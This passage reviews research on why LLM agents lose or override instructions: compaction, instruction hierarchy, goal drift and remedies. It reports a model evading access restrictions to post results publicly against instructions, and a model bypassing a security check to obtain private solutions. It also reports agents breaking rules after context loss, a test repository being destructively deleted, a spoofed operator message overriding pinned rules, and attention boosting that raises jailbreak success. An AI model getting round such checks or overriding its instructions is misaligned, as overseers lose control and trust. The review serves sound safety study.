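| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's main finding is that only 17% of constraints survive on average. That figure includes two methods that write no summary, and results range from 0% to 98%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent. A heading for constraints clearly helped GPT-5.4 mini with research and tool use, but not with chats.

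The chats were an unusually hard case. To reach 100,000 tokens, the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations, so the constraint appeared in the first of many loosely related exchanges. The assistant's replies in all these histories also came from sessions without the constraint. A summariser might reasonably treat a rule that the assistant never seems to follow as no longer in force.

A set of 126 constraints from real software projects avoids this problem, because the agents had the constraints while they worked. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. When gpt-oss-120b had to choose between an action that followed a constraint and one that broke it, it still chose correctly 80% to 86% of the time after compaction. The rate was 80.2% with a method that kept under 1% of the constraints and 83.3% with the one that kept the most. The model would apparently follow many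 of these constraints without being told, so losing them changes little.

Six of the 15 added constraints were easy to check from an agent's actions, and for these the researchers let the model write freely and call tools. The model complied in 27.8% of the clear cases when it was never given the constraint, 73.4% when the constraint was at the start of the full history, and 31.8% after compaction. When the constraint came after the summary, it complied in 99.7%. Compaction therefore removed almost all of the constraint's effect, though the effect was already weaker when the constraint was far back in the full history.

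### Which rules, and which summariser?

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a company rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, then some ordinary work and finally a request that would break the rule. With the full history, no model broke a rule in 189 trials. After the history was summarised once, models broke the rule in 30% of trials, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received the rule did what it forbade in 47% of trials.

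In the trials that an independent judge model scored, agents never broke the rule in the 90 trials where it was still in the compacted text, but broke it in 38% of the 315 trials where it was missing. Some of these trials included text planted to get the rule removed, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary summaries lose rules.

The method of compaction mattered as well:

| What the harness keeps | Violations (%) |
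|---|---|
| Only the most recent text | 38 |
| A hierarchical summary | 36 |
| An ordinary summary | 26 |
| The oldest and newest text | 0 |

The last method succeeded because the rule was in the oldest part of the history. It would not protect a rule the user adds halfway through. The violation rate also rose with repeated compaction, from 0% with none to 78% after four rounds.

When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few developers would summarise an agent's work in 15 words, so the 300-word result is probably more realistic for histories this short.

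Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the percentage of violations, with 15 trials for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent. The summariser's role is well supported, since GLM's summaries kept violations low for every agent, and GLM did badly as an agent when given the other models' summaries. But the choice of agent matters too, because with DeepSeek's summaries, violations ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model was the agent.

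The kind of rule mattered at least as much. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models have already been trained to refuse many requests that would break safety norms, so they depend less on the written rule. A ban on deleting email is closer to a company policy, because deleting email is a normal task for a mail assistant.

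The increase in violations also depended on where the rule was placed. Many harnesses leave the system prompt out of compaction, and violations of rules placed there did not increase. Violations of the same rules rose by 50 points when the rules were given as a user's instruction, 45 as a stored memory and 33 as tool output. In the mailbox, the operator's twenty rules would probably survive in the system prompt, but the user's ban on deleting and her request about the landlord are at risk of being lost.

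### A summary that keeps the rule

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Missing Boundary* whether compaction does harm even when the rule survives, by writing the summaries' content themselves. In one task, an agent investigates a failed software release and prepares a plan to restore the previous version. The agent must not carry out the restoration itself, and if a preliminary check fails, it must report the failure and wait for the person in charge. The check always fails, and a tool for restoring the old version then becomes available.

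One summary said that the check had failed and that a direct route back to the old version was available. With this summary, an agent restored the old version without permission. When the summary also included the ban and the instruction to wait, the same model asked the person in charge. Across four tasks and five models, the results were:

| What the agent has | Unauthorised actions (%) |
|---|---|
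| The full history | 0 |
| A summary with the constraints | 0 |
| A summary without the constraints | 87 |

Each figure covers 100 runs. The results are strong evidence that shortening the history did no harm here as long as the constraints stayed in it. They don't show how often real summaries omit constraints, because the researchers decided what to leave out. The researchers also chose the four tasks because agents had often failed them. Over all ten tasks in that part of the study, the rate without constraints was 62%.

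In an earlier part of the study, which used six other tasks, agents with all their constraints in view still took an available forbidden action in 9.3% of runs, so the 0% figure does not hold for all tasks.

### What happens in real coding sessions?

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction in 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, rather than in arranged situations. They used a model to list the constraints that the programmers had set before a compaction, and it found 269. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them, a much higher share than in most of Wang and colleagues' tests. These constraints were part of the work in progress, and many described the product itself.

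Summaries lost 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that summarisers keep what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can often continue without a rule about how to work, though not correctly. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature from its own files, whereas a user's request not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

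Among constraints that came up again after the summary, the agents broke 7 of the 24 that had been dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that had been kept (19%). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from a 9-percentage-point reduction to a 30-point increase in violations when a constraint is dropped, so they don't contradict the laboratory results. Limits on what to touch were the closest match to a ban on deleting. The agents broke none of the six that had been dropped and one of the 19 that had been kept.

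Of the 33 violations, 26 involved constraints that were still in the summary. If the agents had broken the dropped constraints at the same 19% rate, they would have done so about five times instead of seven. Compaction therefore seems to have added very few violations, if any, in these sessions.

The same researchers also ran agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original version. The summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. Part of that rise may be because the GPT models summarised more often, so they produced a larger share of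 the later summaries.

But missing rules don't explain all the cheating. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction. The GPT models mostly broke rules after compaction, but the timing alone is weak evidence because their summaries rarely contained the rules. Before the next compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that a summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, again a difference that chance could explain.

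A lost rule does harm only if a later step makes the forbidden action useful and the agent then takes it. The laboratory studies always include such a step, and they show convincingly that losing the rule can cause a violation. In the real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never came up again. It is still unknown how often compaction causes violations in ordinary work, and the rate must depend heavily on the job. An assistant that tidies a mailbox, for example, has a reason to delete something at almost every step.

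### Keeping rules out of the summary

Since a summary may lose a rule, the harness can store the rule separately and add its exact words after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. It reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens each time. In a separate test, agents completed 99% of the permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

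A person or a program has to decide what to pin. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each of the user's messages and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness placed after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the added constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summariser to preserve every constraint was much less effective. In the chats, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open model.

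The small model reads only the user's messages, so the list would omit a rule in a policy file that the agent opens. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing old ones. If the mail assistant's user changes her word limit three times, the list could contain all four limits, and the agent would have to work out which one is current.

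A later message can also lead an agent to break a pinned rule. In one of Chen's tests, a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and said that a new policy replaced the pinned ones. Violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rules as the operator's own and stating that no message could override them reduced violations only to 10%.

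## When instructions or goals conflict, which one wins?

The agents that followed the false policy message in Chen's test still had the pinned rule in their context, so their failure was one of priority. In a capacity failure, a model drops one of several instructions that it could in principle have followed together. When two instructions conflict, even a highly capable model can't follow both and has to choose the right one.

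### The order developers intend

Developers rank instructions mostly by where they come from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has six levels in its October 2025 version. From highest to lowest, they are:

| Level | Source |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users |
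| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model |
| User | Whoever uses the application |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

Most studies call the operator's rules the system prompt, but in the Model Spec, the system level belongs to OpenAI, and the mail assistant's operator counts as a developer.

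Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one it contradicts. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. The root level has ranked above the system level since September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the order in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates.

In the mailbox example, the operator's 150-word limit therefore overrides the user's request for a 400-word letter. An email that reads "please delete my earlier message" has no authority of its own. However, OpenAI added in October 2025 that models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. On this basis, a coding agent could presumably follow a style guide it finds in a project.

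The user's ban on deleting and her later request to clear the backlog quickly have equal authority. The later request would replace the ban only if the two contradicted each other, but the assistant can follow both by sorting the mail quickly and asking before it deletes anything.

The ranking also covers OpenAI's own policies, some of which rank below the user's instructions. In March 2026, OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks the model to roast him, which the model should generally do because the policy against abuse is only a default. The model should also follow the intent of a higher-ranked instruction as well as its wording, so it shouldn't look for loopholes in an operator's rule to please a user.

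OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. Experiments are needed to measure how closely models follow the ranking.

### Simple conflicts between operator and user

Training models to follow such a ranking goes back to Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), whose paper *The Instruction Hierarchy* covered system prompts, user messages and tool outputs. *Control Illusion* tested how well six models from 2024 followed the ranking in very simple conflicts. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for a blog post of fewer than five. The other five conflicts concerned language, upper or lower case, word count, whether to use certain keywords, and how often to use them. The study combined 100 writing tasks with each of the six conflicts and tested both ways of dividing the two instructions between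 the system prompt and the user message, which made 1,200 prompts.

The table shows how often models followed an instruction when no other instruction conflicted with it, and how often they followed only the system prompt's instruction when there was a conflict. In the last column, the system prompt also included the rule that the model must always follow the constraint.

| Model | No conflict (%) | Conflict (%) | Conflict, with emphasis (%) |
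|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |

A model that always wrote in lower case, regardless of where each instruction came from, would obey the system prompt in half of the conflicts about case, so 47% is not obviously better than ignoring the source. But the figures also count answers that satisfied neither instruction, such as a reply in English with a French translation. Among answers that satisfied exactly one instruction, the two GPT-4o models followed the system prompt most often, which the study attributes to their training on an instruction hierarchy.

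The models probably didn't fail because they forgot an instruction, since the basic prompts were only a few sentences long and some answers mentioned the conflict. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned it in 15.9% of cases. It followed only the user's instruction in half of those cases and only the system prompt's in a fifth. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12.0% of cases and followed only the user's instruction in fewer than 1% of those.

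The models' default preferences also strongly influenced which instruction they followed. When neither instruction had priority, all six models preferred lower case, texts of at least ten sentences and leaving keywords out. They differed on word count, with Qwen2.5 7B strongly favouring short texts and Llama 3.1 8B long ones. A low-priority instruction is more likely to be followed if it matches one of these preferences.

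In the study's results for marked constraints, stating the priority in words worked much better than relying on the instruction's source. For all six models, it worked best when the statement was in the user's message instead of the system prompt. The models could follow a stated priority, but they gave little extra weight to an instruction just because it was in the system prompt.

More recent models probably do better, judging by the higher compliance in *IH-Benchmark*. However, *IH-Benchmark* tested different conflicts, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI has also built a test set from the Model Spec, with 596 prompts for 225 separate points, or fewer than three per point on average. Each prompt is a short conversation, so the set can't show whether a model keeps to the order of priority over a long run.

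### An investment fund under pressure

In a long run, the influence that competes with an agent's instructions may never be an instruction itself. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that managed the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent read news and prices and bought or sold stocks. The stocks that served one goal worked against the other.

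Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. To measure it, the researchers compared the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal in a neutral run (φ<sub>b</sub>) with the share in the test run (φ<sub>e</sub>):

$$\text{drift}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

If an agent invests 80% of its money in line with its goal in the neutral run and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2.

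In the first test, the agent spent 30 quarters receiving messages that favoured the other goal, but none told it to change its goal. An emissions-cutting agent might read that rival funds were earning more, or that the firm's pension clients needed higher returns. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents meant to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to make money. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both drifted by more than 0.9 from the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini drifted less.

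The researchers then added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal. This nearly eliminated the drift. While designing the test, they also found that messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example towards pension funds, rather than making blunt demands. Both results suggest that the agents had not lost their goal. A fund manager told to make money may reasonably think she should still listen to her clients, and the stricter prompt ruled out that reading.

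In a second test, the agent's main goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached this size, sell the polluting stocks and return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from this goal after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit, even without any messages pushing it that way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Its only lapse after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens was sometimes keeping a few stocks it should have sold. In general, the agents drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

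### Distance or imitation?

A longer first phase led to more drift, but it also put more text between the system prompt and the decision and filled the context with examples of the agent buying polluting stocks. Arike and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two changes.

A test of the effect of distance replaced the whole first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token and so contained no trading. Drift was much lower than in the original test for almost every model and measure, and it rose only slightly with length. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.

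To test whether agents tend to copy their own earlier turns, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had done with a meaningless sentence. An agent that copies itself should then produce nonsense too. Agents drifted more as the number of nonsense turns grew, and the models that had drifted most in the original test seemed the most susceptible. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers consider them "only suggestive evidence".

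Neither test settles the question of distance raised by Gamage's trials. A repeated token is a poor substitute for thousands of tokens of market news, which may take up much more attention weight. An agent that copies nonsense fails to call its trading tools, which counts as the maximum drift even though the agent has not adopted the other goal. The nonsense test shows that these models copy their earlier turns, but not that copying caused the drift in the original runs.

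In a third test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued a first phase that the other had written. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it had after its own first phase. Claude drifted slightly and put some new money into the wrong stocks, which it had never done after its own. Most individual differences were again not significant, but tests of newer models have since given clearer results on the same question.

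### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Given a strict system prompt and messages pushing against the profit goal, all the newer models stayed at or near zero drift for 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

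Each model then took over one of GPT-4o mini's runs for ten quarters, after GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30. The system prompt still stated the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently.

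The Model Spec gives a model's own earlier messages no authority, and these agents had not written the messages in their history, but the history still changed what many of them did. This is better evidence for imitation than the nonsense test, because the copied behaviour actually departed from the goal. However, every model inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may depend on that one history.

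The way the study measures drift also makes the effect look somewhat larger. Its score depends on the money in stocks that fit the goal (B<sub>goal</sub>) and in stocks that don't (B<sub>other</sub>):

$$\text{drift}_t=0.5-0.5\times\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

When the agent has invested everything, this measure is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. An agent that takes over a drifted portfolio must sell those stocks to recover. In a longer test with a planned change of goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. The system prompt told them to use the whole budget, so this was a failure, but a narrower one than adopting the previous agent's goal.

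GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Without that sentence, it had trouble following the goal completely, apparently because it interpreted the instruction differently.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model's own history could keep it pursuing an outdated goal. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited the system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. The model's history and its new instruction now conflicted as evidence of what its operator wanted. The ranking clearly favors the system prompt, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched, but the standard version and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit.

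The effect was smaller in a second setting. In a simulated emergency department, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under that pressure, all except Qwen3-235B recovered well. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran the test only five times per condition, and they counted treating the sickest first as drift, although most people would want a hospital to do that.

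### Does keeping to the ranking prevent drift?

If agents drift because they give too little weight to the system prompt, then the models that best follow the ranking of instructions should drift least. To test this, Menon and colleagues gave agents two openly conflicting instructions and applied no other pressure. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profits, and a user message directly after it told the agent to minimise emissions. A run counted as obedient if average drift stayed below 0.2 over ten quarters.

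GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, and both also resisted drift. The other models don't fit the prediction. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt next most often, but it was among the models that most readily took on GPT-4o mini's drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, yet they had resisted pressure and switched goals promptly when the system prompt changed. The standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 also mostly followed the user, but reasoning made it follow the system prompt more often.

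These results are a good reason not to treat a test of the ranking as a test of drift, but they are weaker evidence of how well each model keeps to the ranking in general. A model that obeyed the system prompt only 80% of the time would still have about a one-in-nine chance of obeying it in all ten runs. The conflict also ran in only one direction, from profit to emissions, and agents in Arike and colleagues' first test drifted more in that direction than in the other. If Gemini favours lower emissions, it would appear to rank users above operators. Swapping the two goals, as *Control Illusion* did with its pairs, would show whether the source of the instruction or its content decided the outcome.

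The difference may arise because the system prompt competes with a single explicit instruction in the open conflict, but with dozens of examples after a takeover. A model could learn from training to prefer operators to users and still have a strong tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains.

### Forgetting or overriding?

The goal-drift studies contain signs of both lost and outweighed instructions.

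At the end of the hardest trading test, Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini seems to have forgotten its goal even though the system prompt was still in its context, but its answer could also have continued the pattern of its recent trades. The newer Claude and Gemini models often named the right goal and still failed to pursue it. Kruthof also found models that restated constraints correctly and then didn't follow them.

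A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell the two apart outside an experiment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access, then posted the results on GitHub.

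This establishes that the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Whoever set the task may have implied that the model should follow the contest's rules, but the explicit instruction to post only to Slack almost certainly should have taken priority.

It is unclear why the model chose GitHub. OpenAI gives no reasoning from this run that mentions the Slack instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer. The model may therefore have lost track of the Slack instruction, or it may have had the instruction available but given more weight to finishing the contest as its rules required.

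Forgetting the Slack instruction doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. It would explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it went around the restrictions to do so. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission when they couldn't get past the restrictions, which suggests that they too had tried to follow the contest's instructions. The new model may have differed mainly in its persistence.

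OpenAI reports a second incident with much clearer evidence. The model got around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so, so it must have known about the check.

A replay could help identify why the model posted on GitHub. OpenAI replayed some of its earlier runs to test a new monitoring system, and researchers could use the same approach here. They could stop the run just before the model posts and ask it, in a side conversation, where it may publish its results. If it answered "only Slack", it would still have access to the instruction. They could also repeat the Slack instruction at that point and let the run continue. If the model still posted on GitHub, that would rule out forgetting. If it didn't, the cause would remain uncertain, because the reminder could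 have either restored a forgotten instruction or strengthened one that something else had outweighed.

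## What helps an agent keep its instructions?

The right remedy depends on whether the broken rule was missing from the context, was present but had no effect, or was outweighed by something else. Most tests of remedies measure whether the agent's work improves but don't check which failure the remedy fixed, so matching remedies to failures takes some inference.

### Keeping the text in the context

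Pinning a rule, so that the harness restores its exact words after each compaction, worked well in Chen's tests. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) propose always keeping the system prompt and the user's messages intact. In their scheme, the agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action and states which exploration each action relied on. When the context exceeds its budget, a fixed program removes the oldest finished actions first, because their results are already saved, and then old exploration. If that doesn't free enough space, the program reports the problem.

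The ban on deleting would remain in the context after this, and so would all the user's outdated word limits. A rule in a policy file might not, since the program can remove the contents of files that the agent has opened. The developers ran one session of 89 tasks and 80 million tokens and found no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions, but they scored only task accuracy, not whether the agent followed its rules. The scheme can also be expensive, because a server reuses earlier computation only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, and each removal changes it. When the context stays close to its budget, the scheme can cost more than running without a cache.

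*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarises its earlier work but always puts the original prompt back in front of the summary. Summarising can therefore lose a rule that the user adds later, but not one in the original prompt. At intervals, the agent uses a short checklist to decide whether to summarise, for example because it has just finished a subtask. On web-search tasks, this method raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points compared with no summaries and cut the cost per question by 30% to 70%.

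A rule can also be missing because the harness never loaded it. Some agents store rules from earlier sessions and retrieve those that resemble the current request. *Decision Context* (2026) identifies two kinds of rule that this method misses. A formatting rule, such as including "USD", doesn't resemble the requests it applies to. A rule that depends on data from a tool can't be evaluated before the data arrives. The paper recommends handling formatting rules separately and searching again between tool calls, so that a rule enters the system prompt when the agent needs it.

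### Repeating the rules

When an agent stops following a rule that is still in its context, the simplest remedy is to repeat the rule closer to the decision. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, tested this in five-turn conversations with open models from 2024 or earlier. Accuracy fell by about 20% over the conversation when the instructions appeared only at the start, but by about 5% when they appeared at every turn. Repetition doesn't always help this much. The closing reminder in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* added only 2 to 6 points when nothing else in the prompt changed.

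The effect of a single reminder may not last. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep a counter while irrelevant text arrived before every message. After its first error, it received one reminder of the exact count. Of the 15 runs with an error, 8 got back on track for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again. In an earlier experiment with only one disruption, a reminder at every step did correct the counter. A harness normally wouldn't know the right count, as the experimenters did, but it could more easily repeat an instruction such as a ban on deleting, because the wording stays the same.

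Adding more reminders may bring little extra benefit. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) restated a simulated character's description during conversations. On one of its scales, scores fell by about 5 points in intervals without a reminder and changed by less than 1 point in intervals with one. Part of this difference arises because the intervals without a reminder include the initial decline. With one kind of reminder, going from three reminders to five reduced the average loss per step only from 2.66 to 2.40 points. Instructions that adapted to the model's behaviour did better, although those results came from separate runs and the instructions also differed in content.

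If the mail assistant's twenty-three instructions average 20 tokens each, repeating them all at each of 200 steps would add 92,000 tokens to the context, more than the mail itself. The harness can avoid this by placing the reminder at the end of the prompt and removing it after the model replies, as Li and colleagues do with their checklist. Each call then includes 460 extra tokens, and the server can still reuse its computation for everything before the reminder.

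### Task lists that the agent writes

Many agents also restate their work to themselves in a task list that they update as they go. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the software turns an approved plan into a list and the agent marks each task as to do, doing or done.

*CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) tested whether such a list helps. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs to solve 40 combinatorial problems, attempting each three times with a list tool and three times without. On the 20 easy problems, 59 of 60 runs succeeded without the tool and all 60 succeeded with it, while average token use rose from 15,000 to 44,000. On the 20 hard problems, successful runs fell from 52 without the tool to 45 with it.

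Most of that fall comes from three problems that Haiku solved every time without the list and never with it. Haiku did better with the list on three other problems, so chance could explain the drop, but the results give no reason to spend the extra tokens on tasks like these. On one of the three failed problems, a basketball schedule, Haiku used 752,000 tokens without the list and only 181,000 with it, so it may have stopped too early with the list.

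Szeider's agent had no compaction, so its earlier lists and instructions stayed in the context. A list might be more useful in longer runs with many pending tasks, and it helped slightly in PM-Bench's simulated week. The benefit may also depend on the model. *Lita* (2025) found that strong models could do well with only a terminal, while weaker ones needed explicit editing and reasoning tools.

A task list is poorly suited to prohibitions, because a prohibition is never completed. The mail assistant could finish every item on its list without ever writing down the ban on deleting. The list would need a separate section for standing instructions, which the agent copies into every update so that the ban stays in the list.

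### Checking the work and dividing it up

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways to make a coding agent check its work. The agents used seven recent models, including Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2, and worked on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the range of average gains, in percentage points, for the main approaches. Costs are relative to an agent without the added check.

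| Added check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to verify in the first prompt | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× and 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.75–0.93× the output tokens |
| Rejecting the agent's attempt to finish | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× and 1.48–1.56× |
| Review by a separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× and 1.00–1.04× |

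The critic was a different model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started with a fresh context. It could run its own tests but couldn't change the work, so it returned its findings to the agent. Some of the gain may come from the second model having different weaknesses, not just from a second check.

Reminders needed fewer resources but were less dependable. A system reminder after each edit raised MiniMax-M2.5's score on SWE-bench Verified by 14.9 points but lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 2.3. Adding a verification request to the user's message lowered Kimi K2.7 Code's score on Terminal-Bench by 8.3 points. Checking can also do damage. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare another test, which removed a component the task required. It passed the same task without the verification request.

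These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how well a critic would catch broken rules. A critic that is given only the rules and the finished work has an advantage, because it doesn't have to process a long history between them. But judge models can overlook violations that people notice, as Kruthof's judge did. And a critic that reviews the mailbox only at the end can report forty wrongful deletions but can't prevent them.

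Another approach is to divide the instructions among several calls or sub-agents. In Harada and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o followed an instruction more reliably when given it alone than when given it with nine others. If ten separate calls each handled one instruction at the higher rate, the rate of following all ten would rise from 0.21 to about 0.54, provided no call undid another's work.

That condition can fail when the calls revise the same text. One call might shorten a draft to 150 words by cutting a required disclaimer that another had added. Llama 3 8B probably lost text in a similar way in Zeng and colleagues' tests, dropping early postscripts when it rewrote its answers. Rules about separate actions are safer to divide, but the calls still have to be coordinated, and PM-Bench's sub-agents scored lower than a single agent.

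### Raising the attention weight on a rule

Developers with access to a model's internals can strengthen an instruction without repeating it. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced a method called PASTA that shifts attention weight towards text the user has marked. Venkateswaran and Contractor's method, SpotLight, and InstABoost, from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, work in similar ways. All three change the scores that an attention head passes to the softmax function. Adding a constant B to a token's score s multiplies its share before normalisation by e<sup>B</sup>. In the toy formula for dilution, the instruction's weight becomes

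$$\frac{e^{B}e^{s}}{e^{B}e^{s}+n}$$

The last column applies settings from these studies to the mailbox example, with a margin of 8 and 60,000 other tokens. Without steering, the weight is 0.05.

| Method | Change to the scores | Heads | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Lowers all unmarked text by ln 100 | A selected subset | 0.83 |
| SpotLight | Raises marked text by ln(target share ÷ current share) if it is below the target, here 0.1 | All | 0.095 |
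| InstABoost | Raises marked text by a constant, here ln 19 | All | 0.49 |

PASTA improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy on four tasks by an average of 22% over prompts that contained solved examples. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared PASTA with SpotLight on IFEval, measuring joint compliance, the share of answers that follow every instruction. SpotLight raised joint compliance from 0.42 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.49 to 0.55 for Qwen2.5 72B, while PASTA reached 0.44 and 0.52. With ten instructions, SpotLight improved joint compliance by more than 30%, but the smaller models started between 0.10 and 0.20, so most of their answers still broke at least one instruction.

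Guardieiro and colleagues tested all three methods on Llama 3 8B. Compared with the instruction alone, InstABoost raised the success rate from 0.69 to 0.88 on tasks requiring a particular emotion and from 0.86 to 0.93 on tasks requiring a persona. It made no difference to question answering. On jailbreak tasks, where success appears to mean answering a request the model would normally refuse, the rate rose from 0 to 0.59. The method strengthens any marked text, so it can also help a harmful instruction override safety training.

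Too much steering can make a model neglect the rest of its input. When Llama 3 8B had to sound sad while answering "How do you define art?", a strong SpotLight setting made it express sadness and ignore the question. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's refusal tests, PASTA made two models refuse every harmless request. SpotLight also increased Llama 3.1 8B's average time per answer on IFEval from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds, and it prevents some caching, which increases memory use. Neither SpotLight's developers nor InstABoost's tested anything like a 200-step run. A company that can only send text to a commercial model can't use these methods unless the provider offers them.

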